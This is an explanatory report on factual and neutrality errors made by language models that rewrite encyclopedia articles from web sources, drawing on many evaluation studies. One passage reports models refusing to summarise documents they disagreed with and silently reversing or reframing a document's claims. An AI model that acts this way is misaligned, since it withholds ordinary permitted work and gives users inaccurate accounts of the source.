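# Factual accuracy when language models rewrite encyclopedia articles from noisy web sources

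## What is the task, and what counts as an error?

Updating an encyclopedia article means changing its text to reflect what has become known since the last edit. On Wikipedia, volunteers do this by hand. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English edition has 120,000 volunteer editors making 120 edits a minute, and any of those edits can leave a sentence in another article out of date. Because people often add news long after it appears, researchers have tried giving part of the work to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model, here called an editor model, receives an existing paragraph and a source, which is a page with new information, such as a news story or blog post. It then returns a revised paragraph.

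Most of an editor model's output is copied from the old text. Its errors are in the few sentences it adds or changes and, less visibly, in those it should have changed but did not.

### The steps of an update

Logan and colleagues defined the task as producing the text an article should have at time t′, given its text at an earlier time t and a set of evidence about the same subject written between the two times. Their example is the article on Tom Kristensson, a Swedish rally driver. The evidence shows that he now drives in the Junior World Championship, finished second there in 2019 and won the title in 2020. The change of championship requires editing an existing sentence, and his results require new sentences. The evidence also includes the number of rounds he won, but the updated article omits it.

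In practice the work has five steps.

1. Find a source. Logan and colleagues supplied the evidence ready-made, from other Wikipedia articles, whereas a working system has to search the web, as the WiNELL system of Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025) does.
2. Extract what is new. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, break both the source and the article into claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. A model then labels each claim from the source as covered by the article, in conflict with it, or absent from it.
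3. Decide whether a claim belongs in the article, and where. Covered claims drop out. Absent claims go to the section they fit, provided they are relevant. Conflicting claims should go to a human reviewer, though Martin and Van Durme's experiments had none and their system simply left those claims out.
4. Rewrite the paragraph around the claims that remain.
5. Cite the source, so that readers can check the new text against it.

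A large part of the task is choosing what to leave out. In Logan and colleagues' collection of past Wikipedia changes, about 80% of updates involved ignoring some of the evidence.

The rewritten text has to be faithful to the old article and to the new evidence, except where the evidence invalidates something in the article. Martin and Van Durme distinguish revision, which adds information when the world has not changed, from update, which edits a text to reflect changes in the world. Copying a missing fact from the French article on a castle into the English one is a revision, and the old sentences can usually stay. Updating is harder because some of the old sentences state stale facts, which were once true but no longer are, and an editor model has to identify these as well as write the new sentences.

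### Wikipedia's three content policies

Whether an edit is acceptable depends on Wikipedia's three core content policies: verifiability, neutral point of view and no original research. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) argue in *Wikimedia data for AI* that a model must also follow these policies to be useful to editors. This requirement is separate from Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text.

Verifiability means that readers can check an article against reliable published sources. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires a citation to "directly support" the text, which means the source must explicitly contain the information and not just cover the same subject. Editors may still agree to leave out a well-sourced detail if it does not improve the article.

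The neutral point of view rule requires an article to describe the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence. Reliable sources can take sides, and many do, but the editor has to summarise them without doing the same. The article can still include an opinion if it names the person who holds it.

Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids conclusions that no source has drawn. An editor who finds A in one place and B in another may not write "A and B, therefore C", even when both come from the same source. Even small words can imply a forbidden conclusion. An example on the policy page pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with the number of wars since its founding. Joining these facts with "but" implies that the organisation has failed, while joining them with "and" and putting "only" before the number implies that it has done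 rather well. The policy allows routine arithmetic, such as working out a person's age.

None of the three does much to catch outdated facts. A sentence that was true in 2019 and cites a 2019 newspaper can satisfy all three and still mislead someone who reads it in 2026.

### Faithful and true

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the sources, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that copies this year is faithful to the source but makes a factual error, and a model that writes the correct year, 1998, is unfaithful to the source.

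In an encyclopedia, the correct but unfaithful answer is still a fault, because a reader who follows the citation finds a different year and cannot tell which to believe. Editors need a published source even for facts they are certain of, so the remedy here is to find one that gives 1998. Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to express this requirement as "verifiability, not truth", which some people took to mean that it did not matter whether articles were true. Wikipedia's "Verifiable but not false", an explanatory essay that is not policy, rejects that reading. A citation does not guarantee a statement's inclusion, so editors can leave out a sourced statement that they know to be false. An editor model that only compares its text with its source cannot leave out statements on this basis.

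A model hallucinates when it produces unsupported claims, ones that neither the source nor the old article states or implies, in fluent, confident text. Research on summarisation also distinguishes two types of hallucination, a distinction that goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. The added material is often accurate, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out, but it is still unsupported.

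An unsupported claim is therefore not necessarily refuted, and in practice it seldom is. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked annotators to compare 320 claims from model-written answers with Google search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. A human reviewer who finds an unsupported claim in an edit will usually be unable to tell from the page whether it is wrong.

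### Noise in the source

Noise is anything in a source that should not reach the article, including much that is true. Irrelevant detail is accurate but too minor for the article, such as the rounds Kristensson won. Commentary is opinion, speculation or colourful wording. The two often occur together. For example, in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results for a question about where peaches come from. Some pages named China, while another contained both kinds of noise, praising the fruit of one farm in California.

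Outdated and false statements look much alike on the page. In the same study, search results for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. The older counts were presumably correct at the time. For the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, one page gave May 30, 2017. That date was never correct, because the season began on April 4 and ended on May 30.

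Cattan and colleagues sorted such conflicts into types because each type calls for a different response. A writer should prefer the recent figure to the outdated one and disregard the false date. Where sources hold opposing opinions, the writer should report the disagreement neutrally, so commentary should not always be deleted. Some kinds of noise are also easier for an editor model to spot than others. It can recognize commentary by its loaded wording and use the article itself to judge what is relevant. But a false date looks like a correct one, and a model with only one source may have nothing to check it against.

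False statements are also the hardest kind to study. Among the 458 search queries that Cattan and colleagues annotated, 62 brought up conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 brought up misinformation. These figures are not rates for the whole web, because the researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts and search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Five cases are too few for a useful test, so *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which uses the same collection, added planted misinformation. Most earlier experiments on false sources also used text that researchers had deliberately altered.

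### A worked example

In an invented example, an article contains the sentence "Anna Reyes has directed the Port Museum since 2019". A blog post from May 2026 reports that she will leave in June in a long-overdue shake-up, and that attendance fell to 210,000. An editor model keeps the old sentence and adds that she was dismissed in June 2026, in a long-overdue shake-up, because attendance fell to 210,000.

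Leaving the shake-up aside for a moment, the addition contains four claims.

| Claim in the addition | What the blog post contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes leaves in June | She will leave in June | Supported |
| Attendance fell to 210,000 | The same figure | Supported |
| Her departure was a dismissal | Only that she will leave | Unsupported |
| The fall in attendance was the cause | Both facts, with no link between them | Unsupported |

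Claim precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, here 2/4, or 50%. The measure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who used it on biographies written by language models. For a text y containing the set of claims A, and a body of sources C, they define

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A).

They counted claims rather than sentences because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for them did. The addition about Reyes is one sentence, and a checker who had to pass or fail it as a whole would fail it, even though half of it is right.

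The formula rests on three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference, because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, but they hold less well for updates. The first is that whether a source supports a claim is beyond debate. A post from May, however, can support only a planned departure, so a strict checker might reject "in June 2026" if the article says the departure happened then. The second is that every claim matters equally, so a false report that a living person lost her job counts no more than a wrong visitor figure. The third is that the reference material doesn't conflict with itself, but in an update, conflict between the old article and the new source is often the reason for the edit.

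The score also doesn't reflect the word "long-overdue". The phrase is in the blog post, so a check against the source finds no error, although the article now presents the blogger's opinion as its own. This is an example of framing, the attitude a text conveys through its wording, emphasis and selection. Methods treat it differently. Song and colleagues skip subjective opinions when they extract claims, which leaves the score at 2/4. If a checker did extract "the shake-up was long overdue", the post would support it and the score would rise to 3/5. Min and colleagues' annotators counted some subjective text as unsupported. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from the search engine Perplexity, 5 were subjective text, often copied from Wikipedia, including a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman. By their standard the score for Reyes falls to 2/5. The score can therefore be anywhere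 from 40% to 60%, depending on how the method treats one adjective.

The old sentence still says that Reyes runs the museum, although the next sentence reports her dismissal. The score misses this error for a different reason, which is that it covers only the addition. This restriction is useful because without it a system could do well by returning the article unchanged, which is why Logan and colleagues scored only updated sentences in their main comparison of texts. Extending claim precision to the whole paragraph would not catch the error either. The old article states that Reyes directs the museum, so the stale sentence would count as supported and raise the score from 2/4 to 3/5.

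Precision does not penalize omissions. An edit that added only the attendance figure would score 1/1 even though it left out the news. Martin and Van Durme found a milder version of this problem when they updated reports with later documents. Writing the report from scratch gave a precision of 0.88 but included only 22% of the new information they were looking for, while their own method had a precision of 0.73 and included 68%. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure coverage, usually called recall.

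Claim precision also doesn't measure whether the source is usable, and in this case it may not be. Wikipedia's verifiability policy bars personal blogs as sources about living people other than the blogger, even if the blogger is an expert. A newspaper's blog may be acceptable, with caution, if its writers are professionals. If the post about Reyes is on someone's personal site, the correct output is the unchanged article.

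If the source is a newspaper's site, one sentence is enough: "Anna Reyes, who has directed the Port Museum since 2019, is due to leave in June 2026." The attendance figure can go in the article's section on visitors, where readers won't mistake it for the reason she is leaving.

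## How do claims that no source supports get into the text?

The invented edit about Anna Reyes claimed that the museum dismissed her and that falling attendance was the reason, but neither claim was in the blog post. Editor models produce such claims in at least four ways. They fill a gap from memory, join separate facts with a link that appears in no source, change a detail while paraphrasing, or cite a real page that does not support the claim. These ways overlap, and readers can seldom tell from the finished sentence which one produced the claim.

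### Rewording alone

A model can introduce an error even when its task requires no new information. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*. They gave models articles from 2020 to 2024 from Wikinews, a news site run by the same foundation as Wikipedia, with the instruction "Revise the following news". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote multiple-choice questions about the events from the original articles, then answered them given either the original or a revision.

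| Text supplied with the question | Correct answers, of 1,857 | Range across the five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 66.7–80.0% |
| Original article | 95.9% | 95.6–96.0% |
| Revision by GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 94.8–96.0% |
| Revision by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.0% | 87.1–89.0% |
| Revision by Gemini 3 | 93.2% | 90.4–94.3% |

Revisions by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Those by the newer Gemini 3 lowered it by about a third as much, and GPT-4o-mini's barely lowered it at all. GPT-4o-mini also wrote and answered the questions, which could have favored its own revisions. But the result was much the same on a second set of questions, written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, with accuracy of 92–95% for the originals and 82–84% for Gemini 1.5 Flash's revisions.

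Lost accuracy is only a rough guide to the number of unsupported claims. It includes questions whose answers the revision merely left out, such as the type of aircraft that helped evacuate a New Zealand navy ship, and it misses inventions that no question covered. The individual failures that Huang and colleagues print, several of which appear below, are more informative about how errors arise.

### Filling a gap from memory

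A language model chooses each word based on both its input text and what it learned in training, and its output doesn't show which of the two a claim came from. The first row of the table gives an idea of how much a model already knows. GPT-4o-mini answered three quarters of the questions correctly without seeing an article, while guessing among four options would have given about a quarter. It did worst on events from 2024, after its training data ended. This is a problem for encyclopedia updates, because the facts that need changing are often ones the model learned in an outdated version or never learned.

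One of the Wikinews articles is about the traveller Viktor Pinchuk, who collects recordings of ethnic performers. It calls the hobby "philophony" and a person who pursues it a philophonist. The revision calls Pinchuk "a self-described 'philophonist'", which implies that he used the word for himself, but he doesn't describe himself as anything in the passage that Huang and colleagues quote. The model probably had no stored fact about Pinchuk, but "self-described" is a stock phrase in news writing and fits the sentence.

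A model's memory can also override a source that leaves nothing out. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked models to summarise each document, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it did not.

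Much of that shortfall came from refusals, which an editor would notice. On documents about subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. It had done so in only 6.2% before the stage of training that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, so training meant to improve the model's behavior seems to have made its summaries less accurate.

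Telling the larger models to reason before writing made their summaries less faithful. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 10.3% of the disagreeable documents faithfully. It often presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment, which is an unsupported claim.

Most of the documents that models disagreed with contained falsehoods. Declining to repeat a falsehood is roughly what a good editor would do, but a good editor would not reverse the claim and keep the citation. The greater worry for updates is that real news can also look false to a model whose training ended before the events happened. Zahraei and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the problem arises only when a model holds a confident belief. On political and moral questions, where models had no firm view, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when it summarised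 without reasoning first.

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. AA-Omniscience tests memory, whereas an editor model has a source in front of it, so a model that guesses freely on this test may still keep to a document.

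### Joining separate facts

A model can copy facts accurately from its source and still add an explanation that those facts contradict. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, gave models timing data from Formula 1 races and asked them to explain a team's tactics using only the data. In one answer, GPT-5.4-mini wrote that Max Verstappen's attempt to gain on George Russell through the timing of his pit stop had not been decisive, because Russell had stopped first. Just below, it correctly listed Verstappen's stop on lap 12 and Russell's on lap 13. The attempt had in fact worked.

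Unsupported claims are more likely when a model writes connected prose. When Santillana asked for free summaries of whole races, the data supported only 49% of DeepSeek-V3.2's claims, compared with 82–86% across the full test. Many of the unsupported claims were narrative details that the data could not confirm. An encyclopedia paragraph also needs linking words to be more than a list of facts, and the ones an editor model adds can easily break Wikipedia's rule against original research.

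Joining can also blur who said what. A Wikinews article about Ukraine reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France "questioned how the Ukrainians were expected to protect Kharkiv". The revision dropped his question and said only that something "aligns with statements from French President Macron and the U.K." A model correctly answered "France" to a question when given the original, but answered incorrectly when given the revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the nearby mention of the U.K. misled it.

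In these cases the model had only one document or one set of data. An editor model that works from several sources has more chances to connect facts wrongly. Experienced Wikipedia editors found connections between unrelated facts in drafts by STORM, a system that writes Wikipedia-like articles from web searches.

### Changing a detail in paraphrase

Paraphrase replaces words with others of nearly the same meaning, and the small difference can change a fact. According to a Wikinews report on a missile strike in Odesa, an employee of Ukraine's emergency service was among the dead, and seven employees were "among the victims". The revision changed this to seven "among the injured". The original wording leaves open whether the dead employee was one of the seven, but the revision counts all seven as injured. Huang and colleagues blame an abbreviation in the revision for the wrong answer that followed,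 but the change from "victims" to "injured" seems the more serious error for an encyclopedia.

An added word can similarly distort a claim. An Arizona bill made it a crime to perform an abortion because of a "genetic abnormality", but not because of a "severe fetal abnormality" incompatible with life. The revision referred to "fetal genetic abnormalities". This phrase conflates the case the bill covers with the one it exempts, and the model answering the question misread it.

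Other paraphrases are true but lead to errors later. In an article about debris from the International Space Station, the revision changed "March 11, 2021" to "March 2021", which is vaguer but correct. The model that answered questions from the revision had to name a day, and it answered March 8. An editor model working on an article that an earlier model has reworded could fill in a missing day from memory.

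Huang and colleagues tested a single revision. The best evidence on repeated revisions comes from Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and fiction, and gave models pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model has to split an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is damage.

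| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

Most rounds did little damage to a document, but the few in which it lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reviewer to spot than a missing paragraph.

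These tasks involve much more reorganisation than an encyclopedia update, so the percentages should not be applied to it. Two side experiments are more directly useful. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of a document of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) intact over 20 edits, but only 59.9% of one ten times as long, which is a reason to give an editor model one paragraph rather than a whole article. Laban and colleagues had supplied every task with related but irrelevant documents, like those a web search would return. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's result after 20 edits from 71.5% to 77.8%, but made almost no difference after two.

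### Citing a page that does not support the claim

A model can cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. This is harder to catch than a fabricated reference, whose link leads nowhere. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, tested research agents, which are models that search for material and write a text with citations. Almost every paper the agents cited existed, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real citations were to papers that did not support the claim. One of these was to record 34407296, a genuine entry in PubMed, the standard index of medical papers.

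The 15.9% may be too high, because another model judged each citation from the paper's title and abstract alone and may have rejected some claims that the body of the paper supports. But a single model supplied much of the sample, and the average rises to about 30% if every model counts equally.

Sometimes the right source is cited elsewhere in the article, and the citation beside the claim is for something else. Revision makes this error more likely, since a model can rewrite a sentence and leave its old citation in place, or move a citation along with the wrong sentence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked research agents to revise their own reports after feedback. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes, but they also damaged parts they hadn't been asked to change, and the share of cited claims that the cited page supported fell in nearly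 every test.

It fell even when the feedback concerned only format, such as a request for bullet points. OpenAI's agent then lost between 9 and 20 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. An agent from the search company Perplexity did worst when told only to reflect on its report and revise it, returning 68% of its reports with no citations. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know why this happens. When they had a separate model make the revisions, more of the content was preserved, but the citations in reports from OpenAI's agent still got much worse.

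### How often it happens

No measurement from 2025 or 2026 exactly covers updating an encyclopedia paragraph from a news story. The closest measurements are of models that write from supplied data or from pages they have found. The last row of the table comes from a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, as summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

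| Study | What the models wrote | Share without support |
|---|---|---|
| Santillana | Explanations from supplied race data | 10–20% of claims |
| Chen and colleagues | First drafts of research reports | 17–37% of cited claims |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Answers to biomedical questions | 16% of citations |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Reports on doctoral-level tasks | 6–22% of citations |

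Santillana's figures are probably the best guide to an editor model, because the models were given everything they needed and did not have to search. Between one in ten and one in five of their claims still lacked support. The best scores also somewhat overstate how well the models did. In Portuguese, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 89%, but it mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts. When models were asked to state every fact they could support, they covered less on average than before.

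The studies differ in what they count as support, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. They also predate the leading models of autumn 2026, and models have been improving quickly on related tasks. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o (late 2024) kept 14.7% of a document intact over 20 edits, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) kept 71.5%.

Similar errors occur when AI assistants answer questions about the news. The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. In the full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing. On the BBC's own questions, that share fell from 51% in an earlier round of tests to 37%.

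People make these errors too, so a model's error rate should be compared with a human rate. The main direct comparison is *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which describes WikiCrow, a system built by the non-profit FutureHouse. WikiCrow wrote encyclopedia articles about human genes by searching the scientific literature, summarising the relevant passages and writing each section from the summaries. The researchers had it write articles on 240 genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia article. Expert graders then assessed 375 statements drawn from the two sets of articles, without knowing which set each statement came from.

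In WikiCrow's articles, 13.5% of statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's. The researchers calculated these percentages from the 340 statements they considered valid, about half of them from WikiCrow. Among the failures, they found 12 reasoning errors in WikiCrow and 26 in Wikipedia, such as conclusions that went further than the cited paper. They also found 10 misplaced or overly broad citations in WikiCrow and 16 in Wikipedia, a difference that could be due to chance.

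The graders were fairly lenient. Bayer's review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, points out that graders could accept a statement its source did not directly support if a biology undergraduate would know it. That rule applied to both sides, so it lowers both error rates without obviously favouring either.

The more important limit is that the result covers only gene articles, a neglected part of Wikipedia. In 2023, FutureHouse counted only 3,639 of 19,255 human protein-coding genes with more than a stub. A popular biography with hundreds of editors might have set a higher standard. WikiCrow also wrote new articles from scientific papers, so it had no old text to preserve and little commentary to leave out. Skarlinski and colleagues limited the result to their system and expected that GPT-4 without the literature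 search would still invent a great deal.

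## How does a source's opinion become the article's voice?

WikiCrow worked from scientific papers, which contain little colourful language. News stories and blog posts contain more, and an editor model can copy that language into an article without making an unsupported claim. The edit about Anna Reyes, for example, copied "long-overdue" from its source.

Neutrality on Wikipedia covers tone and due weight, as Johnson, Liou and colleagues explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide written mainly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia. Tone concerns wording, so an editor should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions. Due weight concerns how much space each view gets.

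### Four routes into the article

A source's slant can reach an article through loaded words, missing attribution, the space given to a subject, or the choice of sources. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that Anna Reyes will leave the Port Museum in June in a "long-overdue shake-up". It quotes a city councillor, Mark Hale, who says the museum lost its way under her, and spends three paragraphs on a petition about café prices.

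| Route | Slanted edit | Neutral edit |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Reyes is due to leave in June 2026 in a long-overdue shake-up. | Reyes is due to leave in June 2026. |
| Lost attribution | The museum lost its way under Reyes. | Mark Hale, a city councillor, said the museum had lost its way under Reyes. |
| Too much space | Three sentences on the petition, in an article of ten | One clause, or no mention |
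| Choice of sources | Hale's view alone | Hale's view and the museum's reply, taken from a second newspaper |

A claim-by-claim check would pass every sentence about the petition, because the newspaper supports them all. It would also pass Hale's attributed view and probably "long-overdue". The second slanted edit is less certain to pass, because the newspaper supports the claim that Hale said this but not the claim that it is true. A lenient checker would still accept the edit because nearly the same words appear in the source.

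AI assistants that answer questions about the news make similar errors. In tests by the EBU and BBC, Microsoft's Copilot used only pages from FIFA, football's governing body, to answer a question about where the 2026 World Cup would be played. It called the tournament a "historic event for global football", and the Canadian broadcaster that reviewed the answer blamed FIFA's press releases for the tone. Models also add loaded words. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that Perplexity called Iran's actions "restrained" and Israel's "aggressive", although the BBC article it was summarising used neither word. Checking an answer against its source can catch loaded words that the model added, but not those it copied from the source.

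Language models easily lose attribution when they condense a text. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, then asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The models added unsupported interpretation or turned someone's opinion into a general statement more often than they invented names or numbers, which was rare. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Hedging did not solve the problem, because a phrase such as "is seen as" still leaves out who sees it that way. One researcher annotated all the answers, which concerned a single subject, so the study is better evidence of the type of error than of its frequency.

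An attribution can also name the wrong party. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, Gemini wrote that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of climate change. CBC's reviewers found statements like this in its coverage only in interviews with experts. In the same tests, Perplexity repeated a satirical column's remarks about the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla, and did not indicate that they were satire.

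Excess weight is harder to show in a single sentence. A news story gives most of its space to the latest event, while an encyclopedia article may cover a century. An editor model that keeps the story's proportions will give recent events too much space, even if every sentence is accurate and calmly worded.

The choice of sources can tilt an article just as subtly. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF noted that these sites leave out the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office. Rewording the answer would not have added this information.

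### What Wikipedia editors found in STORM's drafts

Experienced editors saw several of these problems in articles by STORM, a Stanford University system that Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. STORM used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and worked in four steps.

1. It looked up Wikipedia articles on similar subjects and used their tables of contents to choose perspectives from which to research the new one. For an Olympic opening ceremony, one perspective might be that of an event planner.
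2. For each perspective, a model wrote a series of questions and answered them from web searches. A filter based on Wikipedia's sourcing guideline removed untrustworthy sites.
3. The model drafted an outline from memory and improved it with what the searches had found.
4. It wrote the article section by section, with citations to the collected pages, of which there were about 100 per article.

Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits and more than a year's experience, compared STORM's articles on 20 subjects with those of a simpler search-and-write system. Two editors judged each pair of articles on a scale from 1 to 7.

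| Quality rated | STORM | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 4.03 | 3.63 |
| Organisation | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Relevance | 4.15 | 3.93 |
| Coverage | 4.00 | 3.58 |
| Verifiability | 3.80 | 3.85 |

Only the difference in organisation was statistically significant. The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons, and all ten agreed that STORM could help them with research before writing.

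None of the five ratings covered neutrality, so complaints about it appeared only in the editors' comments. Seven of the ten described STORM's articles as "emotional" or "unneutral". One counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii. Another objected to a sentence, in an article about the film *Gehraiyaan*, saying that a festival screening highlighted the power of stories to reshape narratives about communities. The editor conceded that "technically the source says that", but thought the sentence was promotional and that stating it in Wikipedia's voice was a stretch.

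Shao and colleagues attribute the tone mainly to the web pages STORM found, many of which were promotional. The filter removed sites that Wikipedia considers unreliable, but it was not designed to prevent a promotional tone, and a reliable source can still be biased. A company's website, for instance, may describe its products accurately while praising them throughout.

Almost as many comments concerned facts that did not belong together. The article on the 2022 Australian Football League final contained a long digression about the rock band KISS. An editor of the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor wanted links to climate change removed unless a source made the connection explicitly. Improper links of this kind were the most common error the researchers found when they examined unsupported sentences in ten articles. One sentence claimed that religion had always been the most important part of life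 in Lahaina, citing a page about Hawaiian religion that never mentions the town. Joining separate facts can also affect neutrality, since each added connection makes a subject look more important or more controversial.

### Framing in summaries of news

STORM's editors noticed slant but did not measure it. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) tried to measure it in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it steered the reader towards one interpretation through loaded wording, assigning blame, or what it emphasised and left out.

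In one example, the human-written summary said a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both versions can be consistent with the facts, but the model's leaves out the study and the species, and ends with the uninformative phrase "meat products that contain animals".

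Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries to check the votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed. If the models flagged a share p of a system's summaries, its corrected framing rate is therefore

0.778p + 0.163(1 − p).

A system with half its summaries flagged would get a corrected rate of 47%. The correction assumes that the voting models err equally often on every system's output, but 320 examples across 27 systems are too few to check that.

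Human-written summaries were often framed too, including 31% of those on health and science and about 53% of those on political news. Nearly all the larger models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded the human rate for political news, and many also exceeded it for health and science. Models fine-tuned on the human-written summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. This suggests that models can learn restraint from examples, although some of the models with low rates wrote poor summaries that conveyed little.

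Pastorino and Moosavi compared each summary with a human-written one, so their rates don't show whether a model copied the framing from the article or added it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with their source texts, which were product reviews and news interviews. Most of the models tested changed the framing in 14.5–16% of their summaries, while Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, changed it in 34.5%. About 7–9% of the news interview summaries turned a neutral text negative, and at least as many turned a negative text neutral.

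By this measure, most summaries kept the attitude of the source. Summaries are supposed to do that, but an encyclopedia article should be neutral. If a news story is hostile to its subject, a model rewriting it for an encyclopedia should remove the hostility, even though this measure would count that as a change in framing.

### Can a model find and repair slanted wording?

One remedy would be to give a model Wikipedia's neutrality rules and have it correct its own edits. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can apply these rules. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label 300 sentences as biased or neutral. The sentences came from edits that Wikipedia editors made for neutrality between 2004 and 2019. Half were biased originals and half were the editors' versions, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. No combination of model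 and instructions got more than 64% right, and supplying the text of the neutrality policy made no significant difference.

GPT-3.5, when given no examples, called too many sentences biased (83%), whereas Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. On average, the models recognised 63% of the biased sentences and 53% of the neutral ones. At those rates, checking 100 edits, 10 of them biased, would produce about 6 correct warnings and 42 false alarms. Ordinary text might produce fewer false alarms, because editors had just repaired the neutral sentences in the test, which therefore still resembled biased ones.

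Many of the mistakes came from judging sentences by single words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for opposing armed guards in schools. GPT-4 flagged "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence attributed it to the advertisement.

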